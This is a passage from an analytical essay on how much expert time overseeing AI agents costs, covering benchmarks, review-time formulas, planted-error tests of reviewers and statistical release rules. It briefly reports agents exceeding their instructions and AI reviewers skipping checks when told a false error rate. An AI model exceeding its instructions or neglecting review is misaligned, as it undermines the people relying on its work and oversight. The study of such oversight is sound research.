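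An average gain can also arise without anyone working better with the AI. Weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it, so that each ends up with the better of two results they could have had anyway. Baek and colleagues wanted to know how many people did better than both their own unaided result and the model's. Nobody played the same game with and without the model, so they derived a lower limit from the two groups:

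$$P(\text{gain}) \geq \max_t \left[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\right]$$

Here $F_a(t)$ is the share of people for whom the better of the two separate results is at most $t$, and $F_b(t)$ is the share whose result with the model is at most $t$. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less without collaborating, but only 40% do when collaborating. Then collaboration must have lifted at least 30% of people above 0.5.

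The estimated minimum was 60.5% in one game, 30.2% in another and 35.9% in the third. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each group had only about 20 players and the largest gap between two groups of that size can easily reach 20 points by chance. Only the 60.5% is really convincing, and it comes from the only game in which the average individual gain was clearly above zero.

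### Whether the helper has to be an expert

Much of the help in these experiments required little specialist knowledge. Yi and colleagues told the freelancers to write criteria that anyone could check in a minute or two each. In a job compiling sales contacts at app companies, one critical criterion was to leave out companies based outside the United States. An attentive assistant could have given that feedback at a lower wage. UpBench is therefore good evidence that pointing out specific omissions helps an agent, but weak evidence that a client needs an experienced professional to do it.

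*HiLSVA* (Ai, Do and Wang, 2026) directly compared people with different levels of expertise. Its agent system turns scientific data into images that users can explore. Three visualisation experts, four scientists from other specialities and five novices used it to study a hurricane, a human foot and a tornado. Each person did one task with the agent running almost by itself, one in which they could guide it, and one in which it also asked for feedback and used what it had learned from earlier sessions.

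The tasks took 9.8, 11.7 and 13.5 minutes on average in these three modes. Tasks seemed to take longer when people were more involved, but with 12 participants the difference was not statistically significant. When participants could choose a mode for a fourth task, seven, including two of the three experts, let the agent run by itself.

Ai and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the levels of expertise, but participants answered an average of 11.75 out of 12 questions about the images correctly, which left almost no room for experts to do better. All three wrong answers came from novices. A useful test of expertise needs tasks that non-experts often get wrong, and far more than three experts.

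### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic agent

In medicine, the overseer must be qualified, because the law usually reserves diagnosis and treatment decisions for licensed professionals. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews a patient by text without giving individual medical advice. A second agent checks its messages for such advice. g-AMIE then writes up the case, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician with at least five years' experience later reads and edits all this, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

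The trial used 60 scenarios with patient actors. It compared g-AMIE with a group of early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who did the same interviewing and drafting under the same rules. Experienced physicians oversaw all three. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, summaries and proposals more highly than those of either group, and the final decisions were also better with g-AMIE.

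Physicians also spent less time overseeing g-AMIE than physicians in earlier research spent conducting whole consultations. Because these were separate studies, differences in the cases or the physicians could explain some of the gap. A complete count of physician minutes would also include the follow-up consultations that overseers request when they don't trust the draft.

The trial provides better evidence about the agent than about the overseer. Every group had an experienced physician checking its work, so the differences between groups show who prepared cases best. Measuring what the physician added would require comparing each draft with the version she approved. Some drafts did have gaps for her to fill. For example, one of g-AMIE's notes didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care, and an overseer who checked only for mistakes in what was written could miss that.

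Vedadi and colleagues warn that their trial probably underestimates the clinicians because they were working in an unfamiliar way. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of structured interview. More highly qualified experts are not necessarily better helpers if the task differs from their usual work.

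AMIE, the system g-AMIE builds on, has since interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care visit. One of seven board-certified physicians watched each conversation live through a shared screen, ready to protect the patient, and a different clinician saw the patient at the visit.

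Live supervision makes sense for a first trial with patients, but it can't save much expert time. A 20-minute conversation takes at least 20 minutes of a physician's time, and the visit still follows. Reviewing a finished write-up lets the physician skip the conversation and work at her own pace, but she can't intervene during the conversation. Neither trial had an arm in which patients acted on the agent's advice without a physician, and such an arm would be hard to justify ethically. Trials that combine qualified experts, the latest models and a full count of expert time remain rare.

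### What predicts a gain

Comparing these studies suggests that help works best when the person knows something the agent doesn't, someone can check whether the advice is right, and the agent can act on it. No experiment has varied all these conditions together.

The best evidence on missing information comes from a further test by Wu and colleagues. They gave GPT-4.1 one channel of human input at a time and recorded the share of previously failed tasks it then solved. For tasks that needed authorisation, they recorded the share in which the agent took no protected action without approval.

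| What made the task difficult | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The person had facts the agent needed | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| A requirement was hidden | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people's needs conflicted | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needed repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changed midway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
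| An action needed authorisation | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

Clarification worked best when facts or requirements were missing, and feedback worked best when the work needed checking or had to satisfy several people. Only an explicit veto reliably prevented unauthorised actions. Opening all three channels was best only when the goal changed midway. Several gaps are small and some rows cover few tasks, so the exact order may not hold up. Still, a firm would probably do better to find out why its agent fails and provide the matching help than to have experts do a bit of everything.

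In the clearer successes, people could often check whether their feedback was right. A freelancer could see whether a spreadsheet had the required columns, a programmer could run tests, and a stock manager could see that a shipment had not arrived. When people can't tell good work from bad, as with the fake hotel reviews, their corrections are as likely to be wrong as the work. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments gave the same agent both checkable and uncheckable feedback on the same tasks.

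An agent also must be able to use the guidance it receives. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in HAS-Bench, gained nothing from working with a simulated person. In coding, the person accounted for 41% of the steps, yet the agent produced a relevant result in only 36% of the tasks and solved no more than it had alone. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, usually delivered a proposal on the research tasks but barely consulted the person, and none of its proposals passed.

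The Minecraft experiment shows how much the way an agent communicates with a person can matter. In one version, the agent showed the player a log of what it had done. In another, a language model trained to ask questions consulted the player and turned the answers into a plan. On hard tasks, the second version raised success from 68% to 82% and cut the player's time from 310 seconds to 79. The player's time per additional success fell from about nine minutes to less than two. Wang and colleagues had trained the questioning model on general question-answering data with no Minecraft content, so it had learned how to consult an expert but not how to play the game.

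### How newer agents could change the results

Newer models outperform most of the agents in these experiments. UpBench, HAS-Bench and the programming experiment all used models from 2025 or earlier, and g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen several-fold since its launch in 2025, so results from those older models may be a poor guide to the value of an expert today.

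As agents improve, people have fewer failures to fix. Suppose a newer agent completed 80% of UpBench's jobs alone and the rescue rate stayed at Claude Sonnet 4's 23.3%. If the agent retried every failure, feedback would add only 4.7 percentage points, and a freelancer who reviewed every job would spend about 430 minutes reviewing for each job rescued. The remaining failures might also be the hardest for a reviewer to notice or explain.

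But better agents may also make better use of help. Claude Sonnet 4 was the strongest of the three UpBench agents when working alone and had the highest rescue rate. To keep the time per rescue at 174 minutes, the newer agent would have to fix about 58% of its failures after feedback. That seems possible for an agent that can act on detailed comments, though UpBench's results aren't enough to establish it.

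The time needed per rescue would depend just as much on whether the agent could detect its own failures. If it reliably flagged them, the freelancer could ignore the other 80% of the jobs, and even with a rescue rate of 23.3%, each rescue would take 86 minutes instead of 430.

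## Checking an agent's work: time spent and errors missed

If an agent can't tell which of its results are wrong, someone has to check all of them. Checking takes time, and reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who approves a faulty draft at a glance looks more productive than one who finds the fault, because she gets through more drafts in a day. A firm therefore has to measure both how long review takes and how many errors reviewers miss.

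### GDPval's estimate of review time

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how long checking takes. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average and based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals then ranked AI models' work against a human expert's without knowing which was which.

For the 220 published tasks, experts working alone reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task ($H$). Assessing a finished piece of work took 109 minutes ($R$). GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes ($M$), and graders judged it better than the expert's work 39% of the time ($w$).

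Patwardhan and colleagues then imagined an expert who gets one draft from the model, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the draft isn't good enough. Her expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

She works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone (404/360). If she instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, she needs $1/w$ drafts on average. That takes $(M+R)/w$, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone.

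Reviewing a draft saves time only if $M + R < wH$. With these figures, the model has to produce a good enough draft at least 28% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, did so 12.5% of the time, so an expert who tried one of its drafts first would have worked at 0.87 times her normal speed.

The 1.39 is probably too high in one respect, because the formula gives every new draft the same 39% chance of success. If the model can't do some of the tasks at all, the expert will review bad drafts of those tasks indefinitely. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a real expert would improve her instructions after each failure and review the next draft faster.

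Even if the model never failed, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes waiting and reviewing, so she could work at most 3.56 times as fast (404/113.5). Lijo compares this limit with OpenAI's claim, in its announcement of GDPval, that models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The speed figure is roughly the ratio of 404 minutes to 4.5, and it leaves out the time an expert needs to check the draft.

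Where the true figure lies between 1.12 and 3.56 depends mostly on what happens to the losing drafts. Assuming that the expert redoes the whole task each time is harsh, since other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only that 29% of losing drafts, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, and the expert would work 2.2 times as fast.

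The 109-minute review time is also a rough guess. It came from graders ranking two or more pieces of work for a benchmark, which is a different job from checking one draft before it goes to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that review catches every bad draft, although their graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

### What has changed since 2025

The GPT-5 figures are out of date. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the expert's work on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 80.3%. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the earlier 39% as wins only, but CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reported almost the same figure, 38.8%, as wins and draws combined. If CoinGeek is right, the earlier score is comparable with GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's launch page for a newer model,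 *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score.

With a success rate of 84.9% and the earlier time figures, the formula gives about 175 minutes per task, which is 2.3 times as fast as the expert working alone. Review then takes up 62% of her time, up from 30% with GPT-5. Better drafts can save her at most about another hour per task, so speeding up review now matters more.

These calculations still rely on the 2025 review time. The best newer measurement, from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole job, including prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. It uses records of experts who did the same 220 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. Those experts took about 23% less time than experts without AI, which makes them 1.3 times as fast.

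That is well below 2.3, perhaps because the experts put some of the time they saved into better work. GLM 5.2, an open model, matched or beat the AI-assisted experts' work about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided experts' work. Zeinali and colleagues used an AI judge for this comparison, and some of the difference could come from having different people in the two conditions.

### Time saved and errors let through

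Time figures alone can't distinguish a fast reviewer from a careless one. Lijo's remedy is to report two numbers together. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the times a task takes with and without the tool, the time saved is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{\text{average } T_A}{\text{average } T_B}$$

The second number, $\delta$, is the excess of escaped errors, which are errors still in the work at delivery. It equals the share of delivered work that contains an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they don't. The tool breaks even when the time lost to an escaped error equals the minutes saved per task divided by $\delta$.

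The table applies this to the contract example, with lawyers working alone as the comparison. The last row adds a case where the lawyers skim each of the agent's summaries for a minute and change nothing.

| Way of working | Minutes per contract | Time saved | Wrong summaries delivered | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert alone | 40 | | 5% | |
| Full review | 6 | 85% | 10% | 680 minutes |
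| Escalation | 4.5 | 89% | 12% | 507 minutes |
| Skimming | 1 | 97.5% | 30% | 156 minutes |

Skimming takes the least time of these options, but it saves only five minutes per contract compared with full review. It also misses 20 more wrong summaries per hundred contracts, or one for every 25 minutes saved. If each wrong summary takes up an hour of the firm's time, the firm loses a net seven minutes per contract by skimming instead of reviewing in full.

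A tool can also make work slower but better. Lijo cites a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and their reasoning scores rose by 6.5%. Someone who measured only time would conclude that the tool had failed.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Skimming an agent's work is not enough, but checking can also go on too long. Lijo calculates the best checking time with a model that naval researchers developed in the 1940s to plan searches.

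Suppose a draft contains an error with probability $q$. If there is an error, the reviewer takes $\kappa = 5$ minutes on average to find it, and her chance of having found it after $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. Five minutes of checking therefore finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86%, and fifteen finds 95%. Repairing an error takes $R = 10$ minutes. An error that escapes costs someone $c = 600$ minutes later. The expected total, leaving out the time to instruct the agent and wait for it, is

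$$V + q\left[(1 - e^{-V/\kappa})R + e^{-V/\kappa}c\right]$$

The first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about $q/5$, and finding one saves 590 minutes. The minute is worth spending if $590q/5$ is greater than 1, which means that $q$ has to exceed

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R} = \frac{5}{590} \approx 0.85\%$$

Below that error rate the reviewer should release the draft unread. Above it she should begin, but each further minute is less likely to turn anything up, because she will probably have found any error already. She should stop once the probability that the draft had an error and she missed it has fallen to 0.85%. Solving $qe^{-V/\kappa} = q^{\dagger}$ for the time gives

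$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}$$

The table shows the results for several error rates. The last two columns are for a reviewer who follows the same rule but believes the agent errs only a tenth as often as it does.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Checking time with over-trust | Drafts with an escaped error, with over-trust |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
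| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% | 0 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to less than one minute, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. A firm that buys a better agent can therefore expect its work to become faster but no more accurate, at least until the agent is good enough to need no checking. A manager who sees the same number of complaints after an upgrade might conclude that the new agent is no better, even though its lower error rate has made reviews shorter.

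The constant 0.85% depends on Lijo's assumptions that a draft has at most one error, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer never mistakes good work for bad. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds instead of reading for a fixed time, 0.77% of drafts go out with an error when the agent's error rate is 10%, and 0.60% when it is 30%. She will also miss some errors however long she looks, such as a missing appendix that she has no reason to expect.

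The reviewer must also know $q$, and someone has to check many clean drafts before she can safely assume $q$ is below 0.85%.

### Over-trust

When the agent has a 10% error rate, the over-trusting reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through 7.6 more errors per hundred drafts. At 600 minutes each, those errors add 46 minutes per draft, so although she appears to work faster, she loses about 33 minutes per draft overall.

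Trusting the agent too little does much less harm in this example. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is checks for 11.5 minutes longer than she should, but she catches a few more errors and loses only about seven minutes per draft overall. A reviewer who is unsure how good an agent is should therefore lean towards checking more.

These exact losses depend on the search formula. But Lijo proves that, however the chance of finding an error grows with time, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks longer or misses fewer errors than one who knows the rate.

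### A test on AI reviewers

To test this, Lijo had AI reviewers check AI drafts, which many companies already do. Each draft was a short brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from filings more recent than the models' training data, so the reviewer could not know them in advance. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two swapped digits.

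The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking everything therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it hardly ever checked just part of a brief. At 2%, the reviewer looked nothing up in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. The search model predicts a gradual increase, so this result only partly supports it.

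In the main comparison, the true error rate was 30%, but in some reviews the reviewer was told it was 3%. When told the true figure, reviewers missed no errors in 40 briefs. When told the false one, they made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and missed errors in 22.5% of the briefs, which was nine of the 12 whose drafts contained an error. The false figure saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later losses.

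The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up the line that would reveal it, so errors escaped only when it didn't look. Warning it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and errors still escaped in 17.5% of the briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one model on one kind of task, with planted errors, and the model's instructions stated how long a check takes and how much time a missed error loses. If the true error rate had been 3%, skipping the check would have been sensible, because the expected loss of 18 minutes is less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. The experiment therefore shows how much a reviewer can lose by acting on a wrong error rate. It doesn't show how a reviewer comes to believe a wrong rate, and it provides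 no direct evidence about people, who may not follow the arithmetic at all.

Another part of the experiment gives a reason not to add reviewers by default. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, wrote the drafts and made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief itself, and neither arrangement let an error through.

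### Consultants and permission prompts

People can also work faster but less accurately with AI. In the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants using GPT-4 were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model, and the quality of their work was at least 30% higher. Another task also looked like ordinary consulting work, but GPT-4 handled it badly. On that task, consultants who had GPT-4 and prompting guidance were faster than those without AI but wrong more often. Consultants who had GPT-4 but no guidance were between those two groups on both speed and accuracy, with 70.6% of their answers correct.

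Over-trust would explain this pattern, but so would low stakes. A wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence for a consultant, so someone who knew exactly how often GPT-4 erred might still have chosen not to check. Lijo notes that the published results can't separate these explanations, and that an experiment could do so by varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate.

Software developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally received many requests a day for permission to run a command or change a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

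People can approve almost every command and still read each one carefully. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects all the dangerous ones and nothing else will approve 99.9% of commands. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that the commands got better or that people paid less attention. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This suggests that they engage with some requests, though they may have rejected plans only because they wanted something else.

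There are clearer signs that people find the requests tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

The direct way to test whether reviewers are paying attention is to give them something they should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

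The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, the basis of the "auto mode" that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic's figures also show that human approval would have added little to the classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected 143, but the classifier had missed only six of those. Requiring both to approve every command would therefore have stopped 943, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, but it would have interrupted someone at every step.

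Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". Developers protecting their own code would probably do better, though it's hard to believe they would come close to 89%.

The classifier also does worse on some real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic called the classifier a poor substitute for careful human review of critical systems and recommends that people still check high-stakes changes.

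A firm can use planted errors to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch a share $d$ of the planted errors and also catch $n$ real ones, then the number of real errors they missed is roughly

$$n \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

Suppose the firm in the contract example plants 60 wrong summaries among the agent's during full review. The lawyers catch 40 of them, along with 200 of the agent's own wrong summaries. Since $d$ is two-thirds, they have probably missed about 100 more of the agent's errors, which matches the example. With only 60 planted errors, however, the true number could easily be anywhere from 60 to 170. The test takes 360 minutes of the lawyers' time, plus the time needed to write the faulty summaries and remove them afterwards.

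The estimate becomes less reliable the more the planted errors differ from real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, which left an obvious duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error when it could check only a limited number of lines. A firm that plants mostly obvious errors will therefore overestimate its reviewers. Copying mistakes the agent has made is safer. Reviewers who know that the firm plants errors may also read more carefully during the test than usual.

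A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so planted errors don't measure how often reviewers reject good work. The firm should also include summaries it knows are correct and count how many the reviewers make worse. Anthropic did this for its classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but its published results for the human testers cover only dangerous commands.

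### Making checking cheaper

In Lijo's search model, the best way to reduce both the time spent and the errors missed is to make errors easier to find. If the average search takes 2.5 minutes instead of 5, the reviewer of an agent with a 10% error rate should check for about 8 minutes instead of 12, and the share of drafts that go out with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.42%. Linking each line of a contract summary to the relevant clause might make errors easier to find.

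Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to do something similar for Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the standard display, a long list of the agent's steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

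The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the three summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. The list also took the longest to use.

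For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the display and linked each one to the supporting evidence. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the standard display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgments out of 48.

The published averages imply that those two both came from accepting right answers rather than catching errors, since participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, but it would be worrying if a clearer display made people surer of their mistakes.

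The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. A checklist based on an independent test might work better. For example, software could compare each date in a summary with the dates in the contract and mark the ones that don't match.

Agents can also remove some faults before anyone reads the draft. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before handing them over. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its success rate against the experts rose by five percentage points. By their formula for an expert who tries one draft, that increase saves about 20 minutes per task. But a messy slide can be a sign that the agent has struggled, and without that sign a reviewer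 may be less likely to check the figures.

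## Expert time spent testing an agent before release

Making errors easier to find shortens each review, but a firm can save more time by learning which of the agent's outputs need no review. That testing also takes expert time. A lawyer who grades a hundred pilot summaries may not improve any of them, so success per expert minute falls during the month of testing.

It makes sense to treat these minutes as an investment. Suppose testing takes $F$ expert minutes, after which $N$ tasks arrive and the firm releases a share $r$ of them unread. Each released task saves $m$ minutes of review but adds $d$ errors on average that a review would have caught, and each error wastes $L$ minutes. The net saving is

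$$N r\,(m - dL) - F$$

In the contract example, full review takes 6 minutes per summary. Suppose a cautious rule lets the firm release 30% of summaries unread, and reviewing those would have caught one more error per hundred released. If each error wastes 60 minutes, each release saves 5.4 minutes on average. Testing the rule takes 1,500 minutes if the lawyers grade 100 pilot summaries at 15 minutes each, and the firm recovers that time after about 930 contracts. Over 10,000 contracts, testing adds half a minute per released summary, and the firm saves 14,700 minutes after accounting for it. A firm with only 500 contracts would spend more time on testing than it saved, so it would do better to review every summary.

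### How to choose a release rule

Cho and Sun worked out how to do this testing for systems in which one language model, the generator, produces answers and another, the verifier, scores them from 0 to 1. The generator can use the verifier's comments to revise an answer. Each release rule combines a score threshold with a limit on attempts, such as 0.95 and three attempts.

The method has six steps:

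1. The firm decides in advance on the candidate rules, the largest error rate it will accept among released answers ($\alpha$), the risk it will take of approving a rule that exceeds this limit ($\delta$), and the number of expert evaluations.
2. For each pilot task, it picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the system until an answer reaches that threshold or the attempts run out.
3. An expert marks the answer that reached the threshold as right or wrong. If no answer did, the expert does nothing, but the firm keeps the record because it needs it to estimate the automation rate.
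4. For each rule, the firm counts the marked answers that the rule would have released, $R$, and the wrong ones among them, $B$. It then calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. This is a binomial test, with $p = P(\text{Bin}(R, \alpha) \leq B)$, and a small $p$ is evidence that the rule is within the limit.
5. It corrects the results for having tested many rules, and approves those that still pass.
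6. It adopts the approved rule with the highest estimated automation rate. If no rule passes, experts handle everything.

One evaluation can apply to several rules. If an answer reaches the threshold on the third attempt, its evaluation applies to every rule with that threshold and a limit of three or more attempts. It doesn't apply to rules with other thresholds, because a stricter threshold might have led to a different answer.

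The correction matters because any single test can approve a bad rule by chance. If a firm ran 30 independent tests on rules whose error rates were exactly at the limit, each with a 10% chance of a false approval, it would approve at least one about 96% of the time. Holm's method, a standard correction, sorts the rules by their $p$-values. The smallest $p$-value must be below $\delta/30$, the next below $\delta/29$, and so on, and the method stops approving rules at the first failure. Cho and Sun use a weighted version that makes it easier to approve rules allowing the maximum number of attempts, since these release the most answers at any given threshold. They prove that the chosen rule stays within the error limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, regardless of how the two models work and even if the scores are uninformative.

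### The simplest case

A firm that tests only one rule needs no correction. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row would be $0.95^n$, which is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.9% for 59. So 59 evaluations without an error are enough.

If the experts find one error, the test needs 93 evaluations, and if they find two, it needs 124. The firm has to choose the number of evaluations beforehand. If it plans for 59, finds an error and continues to 93, its chance of approving a rule with a 5% error rate rises to about 7.5%.

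An agent that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires 59 correct answers in a row. With 181 evaluations and up to four errors allowed, the same agent passes about 96% of the time. Every 25 additional evaluations take just over two hours to grade, at five minutes each, but the extra time may be worthwhile.

### The financial questions

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports. A typical question is how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked. The generator was GPT-5.4 mini and the verifier was GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model. The generator got 53.6% of the calibration questions right on its first attempt and 88.7% on its tenth. Releasing the tenth answer to every question would therefore have exceeded the 5% error limit Cho and Sun set.

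The researchers used 1,000 of the questions to check the chosen rules and drew pilot questions from the rest. They repeated this process 30 times for each number of evaluations. They also tried simple rules that use no expert evaluations and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| How the system decides what to release | Expert evaluations | Automation rate | Errors among released answers |
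|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tested rule | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Tested rule | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Tested rule | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 0 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 0 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | 0 | 1.30% | 0% |
| Five scores in a row of 1.00 | 0 | 0.10% | 0% |

More evaluations made the method more likely to approve automation, but they did not improve the AI system. One rule, which releases the first answer with a perfect score within ten attempts, automated 25% of the questions. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved this rule in only three of the 30 repetitions and sent every question to experts in the others, so it automated 2.5% of questions on average. With 5,000 evaluations, it chose the rule in 29 repetitions. The error rate hardly changes because it comes from nearly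 the same 250 released answers each time, three of which were wrong. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 3.5%.

At five minutes each, 5,000 evaluations would take 417 hours, which is a lot for a rule that releases a quarter of the work. Most of those evaluations concerned the lower thresholds, which far more answers reach. Judging by the published automation rates, no more than about 13% were of answers with a perfect score. A firm that tested only the perfect-score rule would probably have needed just a few hundred evaluations, although it is difficult to know in advance which rule to test. The firm would also have had to run the system on about four pilot questions for every answer it could grade, but that is cheap, since collecting all the AI answers for the study cost about $317.

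A firm can also have too little evidence to approve a good rule. On a set of 1,676 harder questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data, but the method never approved it at the 5% limit, even with 800 evaluations. At a 10% limit, the method approved the rule in 22 of 30 repetitions.

The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the system's error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 evaluations for a system with a 5% error rate and 16,300 for one with a 9% error rate. They prove that no other method with the same guarantees can avoid this relationship. Running the AI more often doesn't reduce this number, because the extra runs show how often the verifier accepts answers, not how often those answers are right. A more accurate agent therefore saves expert time both before and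 after release.

### Why a high score proves little

A verifier's score of 0.95 is another language model's rating of the answer, not a 95% chance that the answer is right. On the harder questions, 13.5% of the answers that scored at least 0.90 on the first attempt were wrong, as were 24.7% of those that first reached 0.90 on a later attempt.

Later answers may do worse partly because each additional attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose the generator can't solve a question, and the verifier accepts one wrong answer in ten. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, it has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer within ten attempts.

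A verifier's mistakes often won't be independent, which limits the benefit of requiring several high scores in a row. A verifier that misses a wrong reporting year once may miss it five times. The perfect score was a good signal in this study, but expert evaluations were needed to establish that.

### How many clean audits a low error rate takes

The figure of 59 is one case of a general rule. Lijo gives the formula for $k$ audited drafts without an error: the highest error rate still consistent with them, at 95% confidence, is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. To show that the rate is no higher than $q$, the firm therefore needs

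$$k \geq \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

clean audits. For a limit of 1% that means 299, and for 0.1% it means 2,995.

In Lijo's example of checking, a reviewer should release drafts unread only if the error rate is below about 0.85%. Showing that the rate is this low takes 352 checked drafts with no errors. At 15 minutes per draft, the checking takes 88 hours. An agent with a 0.5% error rate meets the threshold but has only a 17% chance of producing 352 drafts with no errors. A test that allows a few errors and that this agent would probably pass would need several thousand drafts. For rare tasks where errors are expensive, a firm may never collect enough evidence to stop checking.

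### What the test assumes

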